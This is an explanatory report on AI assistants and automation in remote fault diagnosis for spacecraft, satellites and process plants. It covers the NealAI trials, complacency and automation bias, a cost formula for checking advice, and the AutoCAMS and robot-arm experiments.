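A common remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. To search by meaning, it converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers and selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The operator can open the passages and check the answer against them.

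This method has weaknesses that matter for fault-finding. The lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning often represent quantities badly, so an instruction to close a valve at 30 kilopascals might be represented by almost the same list as one to close it at 300. The document collection does not include live telemetry. Spacecraft procedures also refer to other procedures, and a search may find one without the others. Bensch and colleagues suggest using exact database queries for numbers and a knowledge graph to connect procedures, manuals and live measurements. The model would still write the final answer, and could summarise the right passage wrongly.

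### A robot assistant questioned from orbit

In July 2025 an astronaut on the International Space Station tried a language-model assistant while commanding a humanoid robot, two four-legged robots and a rover in an artificial Martian landscape in Germany. He could type questions to the assistant, NealAI, which was built by a team led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues describe the assistant in *NealAI*.

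NealAI uses a language model at least three times for each question. The model first assigns the question to one of five classes: a specific robot action, direct control of a robot, the screen layout, the mission's goals or something general. The software then collects information for that class and gives it to the model, which writes the answer. Finally, the model checks whether the answer strays from the mission, and NealAI blocks any answer that does. This check tests only whether an answer is on topic, so a false statement about the robots can still pass.

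Some questions need current information. If the astronaut asks how the humanoid can pick up a sample container, and the language model classifies this as a question about a specific action, conventional planning software checks what the robot can do at that moment and works out the missing steps. The language model then mainly has to put that plan into words, which is safer than inventing one. But this depends on how the model classifies the question. In one exchange from the session, the astronaut asked how to pick up a sample container, and NealAI told him to locate the handover station and then navigate to it, after which the pick-up command should become available. The model had classified this as a question about the mission's goals, so it based its answer on a fixed summary of the mission instead of the planning software's steps.

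The team also put 387 questions to NealAI on the ground, using simulated robots in different states. One of the researchers judged 76% of the answers correct. If errors were independent, a person who asked five such questions would get five correct answers only about a quarter of the time. NealAI first assigns each question to a class. It answered about 86% of questions correctly when it chose the right class, but only 43% when it chose the wrong one. Accuracy fell to 5% when it misclassified questions about the screen layout, because the model then had no description of the screen.

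Giving the model more information did not always help. When the researchers removed the description of the selected robot and its available actions from the first step, the share of direct-control questions the model classified correctly rose from 71% to 90%, but the share for questions about specific actions fell from 74% to 48%. The list of actions seems to have led the model to misclassify other questions as questions about actions.

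The astronaut first asked five prepared questions in his own words, and NealAI had the information it needed to answer them accurately. He then asked whatever he liked. NealAI had no data on the speed of Bert, the smaller four-legged robot, but wrongly answered that Bert was the fastest. When he asked for Bert's speed, it correctly replied that it didn't have that information. It also misclassified a question about realigning the overlays on his screen and made up instructions for doing so.

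The astronaut rated NealAI between 3 and 5 on scales from 0 to 6. One person's ratings are useful for finding faults in a prototype, but they can't show how accurate it is, because users often can't recognise an invented answer. The session was a demonstration, and nobody measured whether NealAI made him quicker or better at running the robots.

People who work in spaceflight expect much more before depending on such a system. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025) interviewed three astronauts and 12 other specialists for *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*. One engineer wanted things to work "ten times out of ten". An instructor would restrict an assistant to a support role until its answers were reliable, and would not first use it on a spacewalk or to explore the Moon. Another saw no advantage in asking an AI during a spacewalk outside the Station, where the crew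 can immediately talk to someone they have trained with.

They also wanted an assistant that works without a connection to Earth. That may conflict with their demand for reliability, since the model has to fit on whatever computer the crew have with them. DLR chose a small model partly for this reason, and Knestel and colleagues suspect that its small size contributed to the misclassified questions. They planned to try a larger one.

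### Separating questions from actions

If a language model sometimes makes things up, a designer can restrict what its output can do. The 2026 design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, built around the ammonia alarm on the Space Station, separates actions that gather information from actions that change the spacecraft. The language model may propose only information-gathering actions from a fixed list, such as asking the crew a question or requesting a measurement from a robot. It can't restart a unit or open a vent.

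Conventional software, rather than the language model, keeps the official record, ranks the causes, checks whether each request is permitted and carries out any change to the equipment. While a crew is aboard, the crew must authorise any such change, except for safety responses approved in advance, such as isolating the ventilation. The language model can't declare the fault resolved without a suitable measurement and the crew's approval.

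The record includes the source, time and quality of each piece of evidence. It distinguishes between a robot measuring no ammonia, a robot trying to measure and failing, and nobody taking a measurement. If the software stored all three as "no ammonia found", a broken sensor would look like clean air. When crew members report something, the assistant repeats it back for confirmation and stores their original words. This might have caught some of the misheard words in HERA.

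The design also keeps the most likely cause separate from the safest response. In the ammonia example, the crew report no irritation or haze, which makes a real leak less likely, but they stay isolated. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a leak has fallen from 50% to 20%, that waiting longer does 1 unit of harm, and that walking into ammonia does 1,000. Returning now has an expected harm of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the crew should wait until the chance of a leak is below one in 1,000. The robot's clean reading helps but covers only one spot, so the design requires a separate measurement of the cabin air before anyone goes back in.

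Lopez-Francos and colleagues also outline how the same method could deal with a second, hypothetical case, a power fault at a lunar base. The voltage is unstable and a connection is running hot, which might mean a fault in the equipment on either side, a bad connector or a damaged cable. A robot takes close-up and thermal pictures and finds a dusty, half-seated connector beside a normal cable. The assistant can then offer options such as isolating that part of the network or rerouting the power.

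The researchers built a prototype for the ammonia case, and it completed the sequence in the run they report. That run used simulated spacecraft telemetry, a simulated ammonia reading, and a ground robot in place of the free-flying one. It was a demonstration, and the researchers have not yet tested the design with missing, late or contradictory evidence.

Because of this separation, a sentence the model invents cannot restart a machine by itself, but it can still mislead the crew who authorise the restart. The model both explains the evidence to them and proposes what to collect next, so it might leave out the evidence that would have changed their minds. Their authorisation is a much stronger safeguard if they can inspect the measurements themselves instead of relying only on the model's account.

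### Satellites and process plants

Operators of large satellite fleets face a similar problem, with far more machines than they can examine one by one. SpaceHMchat is a language-model assistant for managing the health of satellites' power systems. It first identifies the power system's operating condition, then calls separate programs that look for abnormal behaviour. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) reports the developers' tests of that first step. In 50 tasks, SpaceHMchat took 350 reasoning steps, got every one right, and gave each answer within three seconds. Ten repetitions on the same sample gave the same conclusion.

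A perfect score in 50 tasks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, because an event that has not occurred in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Using the 350 steps instead would give a limit below 1%, but steps in the same task share the same data and are unlikely to be independent. Repeating one sample shows that the software is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong on a different sample. These figures also describe only the software, not how well an operator works with it.

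In a chemical plant, a control-room operator runs the process from behind a wall or from another building. One failed pump can set off dozens of alarms as temperatures and pressures change further along the line. An assistant can group the alarms under a likely cause and recommend a response, as Daphne-AT does for a cabin. But the process keeps running while the operator considers the advice, and following it changes the readings that might confirm it.

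Suppose a reactor is getting hotter. The assistant diagnoses a sticking valve in the cooling system and advises the operator to reduce the flow of raw material. The operator does so and the temperature falls. Reducing the flow would lower the temperature whether the valve was sticking, a heat exchanger was blocked or the raw material was too concentrated, so the result does not confirm the diagnosis, although it may seem to. If the real cause is the heat exchanger, the operator may have the valve repaired, restore the flow and see the temperature rise again.

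A fair trial of such advice would give operators the same simulated faults with and without it, and score diagnosis separately from recovery. Some of the advice would also have to be wrong, as in the experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system. Otherwise, an operator who checks every recommendation and one who accepts them all could get the same score.

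## Why can a reliable assistant leave its operator less able to cope?

An assistant that does the ordinary work well leaves its operator with the cases it can't handle, and with less practice at handling anything. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

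Operators need skill to take over, and physical skills fade without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner and struggle to tell whether a swinging temperature comes from a fault or from their own corrections. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

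Operators also need to understand the process. Bainbridge argues that people build this understanding by acting on a process and seeing what happens, and that they recall best what they use often. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

Watching is also difficult because the operator can't check the computer's decisions by repeating them. The computer is there because it can weigh more factors, and do so faster, than a person can, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs, which were growing in number, as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

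Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. She does not oppose automation, and she thinks only a reliable automatic response is adequate where a plant can fail within seconds.

### Four ways to be unprepared

Suppose the assistant in the spacecraft cabin attributes the rising carbon dioxide reading to a faulty sensor, but the filter is clogged. A crew member might replace the sensor without checking the filter. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its possible errors warrant, so the crew member would be complacent if the chance of a wrong diagnosis justified checking the filter. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people have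 several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Bainbridge writes that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Complacency shows in what people look at before they act. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a version of the AutoCAMS life-support simulator that hides each reading until a participant clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify, so researchers can compare the readings a participant opened with those needed for the check.

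Another crew member might see that the filter is clogged and replace the sensor anyway. This person has checked, but has given the advice too much weight. *Automation bias* means letting automated advice replace or outweigh other available information, so it covers both this crew member and one who never looks. Both make a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong advice. Advice that names a specific action seems to be one trigger. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though what they could feel contradicted it, and the damage was greater when the software also recommended a response. Remote operators often lack physical cues that could contradict the advice.

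Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people can look at contradictory information without taking it in. This would look like a proper check in a record of clicks. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms. Making operators log the readings was a common way to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If the assistant stops working, the crew member has to control the air by hand. Someone who has lost track of the system's state won't know how fast the gas has been rising or what the software has already tried. People lose track when they take no part in the control, and automatic control can make this worse by hiding a fault. If software runs a fan harder to make up for a clogging filter, the reading stays normal until the fan reaches its limit. The crew member is then slow to act, asks basic questions, or takes an action that would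 have suited the situation an hour earlier.

Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used this time to build up predictions and decisions, which a screen of current values can't immediately replace. But automation doesn't always reduce this kind of thinking. In one study she cites, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

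Finally, the crew member may know exactly what is happening but have lost the skill to correct it. This happens after time without practice, and the crew member overshoots and makes extra adjustments, as a beginner would. Half an hour with the displays would help someone who has lost track of the situation, but it would do little for someone who has lost the skill. An experiment that measures only *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well people perform after the assistant fails, can therefore confuse the two problems. Skill is also the slowest of these abilities to fade, so a session of a few hours may not show its loss.

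### How not checking becomes a habit

Each piece of correct advice gives the operator a reason to trust the assistant slightly more, and an operator who trusts it more checks it less. Most of the unchecked advice is also correct, so checking less usually does no harm and comes to seem safe. Manzey and colleagues expected trust and automation bias to develop through this kind of feedback. In their second experiment, the assistant's failures had stronger effects than its reliable performance, which suggests that a failure can interrupt the habit of checking less.

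But the operator has to notice the failure. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 pieces of advice and ten are wrong. If the operator checks one piece in five and a check catches an error 90% of the time, checking reveals about 1.8 of the ten on average. Suppose one in ten of the remaining errors does harm that the operator can trace to the advice, while the rest cause later delays that nobody connects with it. That adds about 0.8, so the operator learns of about 2.6 errors on average.

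If the operator then checks only one piece in twenty, the expected total falls to 1.4. The assistant is wrong as often as before, but it now seems almost twice as reliable, which appears to justify checking even less.

A run of correct advice is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. An assistant that is wrong once in 100 times has about a 60% chance of being right 50 times in a row, compared with about 95% for one that is wrong once in 1,000 times. After 50 correct answers, an operator has little basis for telling which one they are using, although the two may need quite different amounts of checking.

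### When a check is worth its cost

A check takes time that the operator could spend on something else. On average, it pays when

p·q·L > c

In this formula, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that the check finds the error in time, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the work needed to check. L and c must be in the same unit, here seconds of work.

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and finds 90% of errors, and an undetected error wastes an hour. If the advice is wrong once in 100 times, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 3,600 = 32.4 seconds, which is more than it takes, so the operator should check. If the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, a check saves an average of only 3.24 seconds and isn't worth making.

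The operator who checked one piece in five had an assistant that was wrong once in 100 times, so checking was worthwhile. But that operator knew of only 2.6 errors in 1,000. Using this figure for p gives a saving of about 8.4 seconds, so a 20-second check looks wasteful. The operator's arithmetic is right, but the estimate of p is too low because the operator skipped most checks.

A larger loss can make checking worthwhile even when errors are rare. At one error in 1,000, the 20-second check is worthwhile if an error loses more than about 22,200 seconds, or just over six hours. With a loss of 30 days, about as much time as the Opportunity rover lost in the dune, a check would be worth making even if it took 38 minutes. How often to check an assistant therefore depends on how much an error would lose as well as on the assistant's accuracy. For example, an operator might sensibly verify its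 advice on where to drive but not on where to point a camera.

The formula doesn't account for the fact that a check can lead an operator to reject correct advice or take attention from more urgent work. It also leaves out losses that are hard to express in seconds, such as a death. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. So an instruction to check everything may remove the benefit of having an assistant.

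### Is complacency an error?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal. They argue that an operator who checks a reliable system less often may be dividing attention sensibly.

Operators are sometimes right not to check an assistant's advice. If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 times, each error wastes an hour and each check takes 20 seconds, checking 1,000 pieces of advice would take more than five and a half hours and save an average of 54 minutes. Some advice will eventually be wrong, and an investigator will find that a check would probably have caught it, but that doesn't show that the operator had a bad policy. Not checking is a mistake if the advice is wrong once in 100 times, or if an error could strand a robot for a month.

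Researchers therefore need a standard before they can call anyone complacent. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance", which we can apply only if we know what optimal monitoring is. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention, and concludes that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. This need not conflict with the formula above, where a lower p makes a check less valuable, because the formula is about verifying a single piece of advice, while the model is about dividing attention among several simultaneous tasks.

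When the researchers applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. The researchers therefore conclude that complacency doesn't fit as an explanation for the poor monitoring overall. Monitoring that falls short of the optimum is not enough to show complacency, because people may still be learning where to look.

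People can also make too little use of good advice. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, participants made better judgements with an aid that was 85% or 96% reliable than with one that was 60% reliable. They still benefited much less from the aid than an ideal user would have, however it presented its judgements. We can't tell from a measure of inefficiency alone whether someone trusted an aid too much or too little.

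Both sides of this dispute assume that operators choose whether to monitor well, but sometimes they may have no choice. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. That argument concerns only perfect attention, so it doesn't tell us how long a particular operator should last. But if a job requires someone to watch a quiet screen for a whole shift, a signal missed in the sixth hour is mainly the fault of the job's design.

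To call an operator's reliance excessive, we would need to know how often the assistant is wrong in that kind of situation, since an average taken mostly over easy cases can hide a high error rate in hard ones. We would also need to know how long a check would have taken, what it would have found, how much harm an error could do, what else needed attention at the time, and which of these things the operator could have known. An operator whose employer has never disclosed the assistant's error rate has to estimate it from experience, with the bias described above. The employer may also weigh a check differently, because the operator spends the 20 seconds while the employer bears most of the loss from an error.

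### Why distance makes checking harder

Distance usually makes a check slower (raising c) and less likely to find an error (lowering q). Suppose an engineer beside a machine can check a diagnosis in 20 seconds with a 90% chance of finding an error. A remote operator has to drive a robot round to the other side, which takes three minutes, and the narrow, compressed picture reveals the error only half the time. If the advice is wrong once in 100 times, the engineer's check is worthwhile when an error would cause a delay of more than about 37 minutes. For the remote operator, the delay would have to exceed ten hours. The remote operator may therefore be right to check less, even with an identical assistant. But some losses also grow with distance. A robot stuck in a sealed cell may cause a delay of far more than ten hours, which would make the three-minute drive worthwhile.

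A crew on the way to Mars can wait 44 minutes for an answer from an expert on Earth. If they can do other work in the meantime, they may lose little time. If the fault gets worse within ten minutes, the answer will come too late to prevent the loss, so q is zero however good the expert is. q is also close to zero when the check repeats the assistant's mistake, as a second vibration sensor would on the transformer near the roadworks.

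Designers can change both quantities, for example by putting a live camera view beside the advice so that operators can check it at a glance. Manzey and colleagues expected complacency to depend partly on how much effort checking takes, which fits the formula.

An operator's own skill also affects q. The engineer's 20-second check saved an average of 32.4 seconds. If lack of practice reduces the engineer's chance of finding an error from 90% to 50%, the average saving falls to 18 seconds, which is less time than the check takes. The engineer may then reasonably stop checking and lose one more chance to practise.

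## What happens in experiments when the assistant is wrong or stops working?

Researchers can't easily measure how often a check finds an error in a real control room, because people may never learn that the advice was wrong. In a simulator, researchers choose when the assistant will fail, and they can record what each operator looked at before accepting its advice. They have done this with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, and with a simulated space robot arm.

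### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated capsule

Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments with AutoCAMS, in which five subsystems automatically keep the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of a space capsule within range. Faults occur in the oxygen and nitrogen equipment. For example, a valve may leak, block or stick open, or a sensor may fail. When the alarm comes on, the operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and send the matching repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is complete the operator has to keep the affected subsystem in range by hand. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide reading once a minute and click an icon about twice a minute to confirm the link with the spacecraft.

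In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to manage every fault by hand in a session of four and a half hours, and all of them passed a test. On another day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, one group of 14 continued by hand and the other three groups of 14 each had a different assistant. The diagnosis-only assistant named the fault. The advisory assistant also listed what to do about it. The full assistant did both and, once the operator confirmed, carried out all the actions, including control of the subsystem during the repair. The researchers told the students who had an assistant that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

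The assistants clearly helped while their diagnoses were correct. In the opening block, between 81% and 87% of each group's first repair orders were right. This rose to about 100% with an assistant, while students who continued by hand averaged 91%. Workload ratings fell in every group, and fell most with the full assistant.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Advisory | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the correct repair order (seconds) | 28.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
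| Time oxygen was out of range during faults (seconds) | 143 | 138 | 103 |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

The full assistant kept the oxygen steadier, as might be expected, because it did the controlling. More surprisingly, its users also ordered the repair seven or eight seconds sooner. All three assistants offered the same diagnosis, so the students with the full assistant must have accepted it faster.

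Students also skipped part of the check when it was laborious. They could confirm most diagnoses from readings alone, but for the most complex faults they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. Across the three assistants, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The shortfall on complex faults was largest with the full assistant, whose users tended to open the readings and skip the intervention. We would expect this from the formula for a worthwhile check, because the intervention makes checking more laborious and so raises c.

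At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, each assistant named the wrong fault. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students with no assistant, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had assigned students to groups at random, so most of the 18 students who followed the assistant would probably have been right without it.

The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three assistants. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but all three assistants made the same mistake at the same stage, which is a reason not to expect one. In the study of pilots and icing, the more automated software did more harm. The other version left pilots to choose the response themselves, which gave them one more opportunity to notice that something was wrong.

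### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had skipped at least one of those readings.

The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct, presumably because the numbers didn't match what the assistant had told them. The students who missed it spent the same time per reading as before. The two groups had not differed in this way on the earlier faults, so nobody could have predicted from these times who would miss the error.

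These results set an upper limit of 69% on q, the chance that a check finds an error. Twenty-four students rejected the wrong diagnosis. If all 24 opened every necessary reading, complete checks found the error in 24 of 35 cases. The figure is lower if some of them spotted the error from only part of the evidence. The students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the assistant, so a remote operator with a poor camera view is unlikely to do better.

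### Taking back manual control

In the last block, the students worked without the assistants. They diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster, as one would expect after practice. Those who had used the diagnosis-only or advisory assistant had also become much better at keeping the oxygen in range by hand, but those who had used the full assistant were slightly worse at it than when they started.

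The likely cause is a lack of practice. With the less automated assistants, students had to control the subsystem themselves for at least a minute during each repair, or at least 18 minutes over 18 faults. Students with the full assistant had no such manual control. Diagnosis may have held up because students in all three groups still opened over 90% of the necessary readings and so kept practising it, which an operator who had stopped checking would not.

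This is fairly weak evidence that people lose skills. The students had learned the task only recently and used the assistant for two hours, so they had little expertise to lose. Most of them probably missed the chance to improve instead. Manzey and colleagues also call the indications weak, but think a laboratory experiment may underestimate the effect.

### What an earlier failure changed

The second experiment, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported in *Misuse of automation*, used only the full assistant, with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. The students practised for about four hours on the first day and took a 45-minute test on the second, and only those who passed went on. The researchers again warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. They also told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, although no session lasted that long, so that nobody could guess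 when it would end.

For half the students, the assistant misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected this final diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the assistant had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another.

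Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the assistant fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an early failure. The difference was statistically significant. This result is one reason to train operators with deliberate failures.

Trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and they kept checking at that rate even after their trust had returned. Their trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to how carefully they were working.

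A longer run of correct advice did not make people more likely to be misled. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. These numbers are too small to show that long runs help, but they don't fit well with the idea that each correct answer makes an operator check a little less. The habit of checking less may form within the first few faults, or it may take much longer than two hours.

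The questions at the end helped to explain why 11 students were misled. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was well below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the assistant, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

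Manzey and colleagues attribute the four students' faulty reports to inattention, which is probably right. But the wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so some of the students may have noticed the low figure, accepted the diagnosis, and then remembered the figure as normal.

The share of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis varies a lot between studies. It was 43% in the first 2012 experiment and 20% in the second, and stricter preparation may account for some of the fall. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar tasks in which it was 21% and 75%. None of these figures can be assumed to hold in another workplace.

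### When is a fallible assistant still better on average?

The first experiment allows a rough calculation. Let w be the proportion of the assistant's diagnoses that are wrong. Operators with the assistant were right about 100% of the time when its advice was correct and 57% of the time (24 of 42) when it was wrong, so their average accuracy is

(1 − w) × 100% + w × 57%

Operators working by hand were right 91% of the time. If w is the share of the assistant's diagnoses that are wrong, operators using it are right 100 − 43w percent of the time, which equals 91% when w is 9/43, or about 21%. On this measure, operators do better with the assistant than by hand as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses are wrong.

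With only 42 students, the real share who would follow a wrong diagnosis could plausibly be as low as 29% or as high as 58%, which would put the break-even point at 31% or 16% respectively. On the fault that the assistants got wrong, 93% of the unaided students were right, and using that as the manual score instead of 91% lowers the break-even point to 17%.

The calculation also treats 57% as a constant, but the figure almost certainly varies with the assistant's reliability. Operators whose assistant was wrong one time in five would soon notice and check more carefully, as the students did after an early failure, though they might also begin to reject correct advice. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, cite a review of earlier research which found that people cope much worse with a failure when the automation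 has been highly reliable. So operators whose assistant is wrong once in 1,000 times may be right much less than 57% of the time when it is wrong, though such errors would be too rare to affect their average much. Even if every operator followed every wrong diagnosis, their average would still exceed 91% as long as fewer than 9% of the assistant's diagnoses were wrong.

Average accuracy therefore strongly favours a good assistant, but it counts all mistakes as equal. Over 1,000 faults, operators working by hand would make 90 wrong diagnoses, while those using an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time would make about four. If each mistake wastes an hour, manual work loses 90 hours and assisted work about four. But if one of those four mistakes strands a robot for 30 days, or 720 hours, assisted work loses about eight times as much time as manual work, despite being 99.6% accurate.

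This example is a little unfair, because any of the 90 manual mistakes could also have stranded the robot. The assistant is the worse choice only if the mistakes it causes are more serious on average than the ones it prevents. They may sometimes be, because someone who has accepted a wrong diagnosis has stopped looking for the real cause. If a full assistant has been doing the manual control, that person may also be less able to hold the system steady while things get worse. But an assistant that fails only on very hard faults may do little extra harm, since people would often have got those wrong anyway.

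Trials can easily miss the rare failures that matter most. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* calls rare, unexpected failures of imperfect automation "black swans". If an assistant makes an error once in every 1,000 faults, a trial with 100 faults has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Whether operators can see the failure also matters. Sebok and colleagues built a tool for NASA that predicts how astronauts will perform when automation fails. It adds a penalty when nothing draws attention to the failure, such as when a display keeps showing figures from a broken sensor. There is no penalty if the display goes blank or shows a large X. They based this partly on an experiment in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), which compared wrong advice with missing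 advice at an assistant's first failure. According to Sebok and colleagues, operators were significantly biased towards following guidance that was wrong but plausible. The tool gives equal weight to this penalty, the automation's reliability and the degree of automation, which is a convenient simplification, and other situations might call for different weights.

### A robot arm whose automation fails

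A moving robot arm gives its operator less time to respond than AutoCAMS, where a wrong diagnosis has no effect until the operator acts on it. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) asked 36 people to act as an astronaut flying a simulated arm to a series of targets. The automation recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage at which it helped. With earlier-stage help, the operator saw how far the arm had strayed from its path and steered it back. With later-stage help, the automation flew the path itself. In some runs, either the path control or the hazard-avoidance system failed.

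While the automation worked, performance improved and workload fell with each later stage. When it failed, the consequences were severe for participants with later-stage automation. Li and colleagues warn that the outcome could be catastrophic if people don't notice such failures or can't easily recover from them. They recommend a medium stage of automation, which helps enough in routine work and leaves the operator better able to cope with a failure.

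*Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction* (Sebok, Wickens and Gacy, 2011) explains why a robotic arm in space is hard to steer even when nothing has failed. The operator has few cameras and little choice of lighting. Pushing the stick one way may move the arm another way on the screen, and the arm could hit many surfaces. In NASA's training simulator, seven cameras cover a room 30 metres long, and the operator can display three views at once. An operator concentrating on the view that guides the gripper to its target may not look at the one showing the arm's elbow close to a wall.

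Someone who expects collision avoidance to prevent impacts has less reason to look at the elbow. If the system fails, there may be no sign of it, because a hazard detector that has stopped working is as silent as one that has found no hazards. Later work from the same project supports this emphasis on where people look. *Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic Arm Controller* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) compared human operators with a computer model of an operator. The model used people's patterns of looking to predict how they would respond to a failure, and its predictions agreed with the human results.

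### A contrary result from the same kind of task

Not every experiment supports a medium degree of automation. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested three degrees on an earlier version of the same life-support task. At the lowest, software guided operators in finding the fault. At the medium degree, it diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery. At the highest, it also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The automation failed completely in 10% of the trials.

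When the automation failed, operators took longer to identify faults, as expected. But those used to medium help slowed down more than those used to the most help. Records of what operators had looked at suggested that, while the automation worked, those with the most help, who didn't have to carry out the recovery, had used the time to examine the fault for themselves. This may have kept them better prepared.

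Manzey and colleagues doubt that the result is so clear, because time pressure differed between the versions and practice effects were strong. The most automated version always allowed a fixed interval for a veto, so operators gained nothing by accepting a diagnosis quickly and had spare time to check it. In the 2012 experiment, by contrast, the full assistant began the repair as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, and students with this assistant confirmed sooner and checked less.

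If that explanation is right, the pause may have mattered more than the degree of automation. A designer could add a short compulsory wait so that operators put some of the effort the assistant saves them into checking, though neither team tested this directly. A wait would not help when an arm is about to hit something.

The two experiments also conflict less than they appear to. Lorenz and colleagues found that people who had used the highest automation diagnosed faults faster after losing its help. Manzey and colleagues found that such people were worse at controlling the oxygen by hand, but no worse at diagnosis. A full assistant may well leave its operator able to diagnose a fault but less able to keep the system running.

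### Eighteen experiments taken together

Single experiments with 36 or 56 people can't settle how much automation is too much. The NASA tool therefore relies on a meta-analysis, which statistically combines 18 earlier experiments from fields such as process control and aviation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

These experiments measured performance in very different units, such as seconds, errors or scores, and seldom reported effect sizes that could be pooled. The researchers therefore ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people performed with each one. They treated two systems as tied if the difference in performance was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes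 with worse performance.

The 2012 AutoCAMS experiment shows how this works. Three assistants make three pairs. In manual control after the assistant was gone, the diagnosis-only and advisory groups count as tied, and both did better than the group with the full assistant. In two pairs, then, the more automated assistant did worse, and the third pair is a tie:

tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

The more automated system did worse in two of the three pairs and better in none, and the other pair was a tie.

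The researchers averaged these values across the experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

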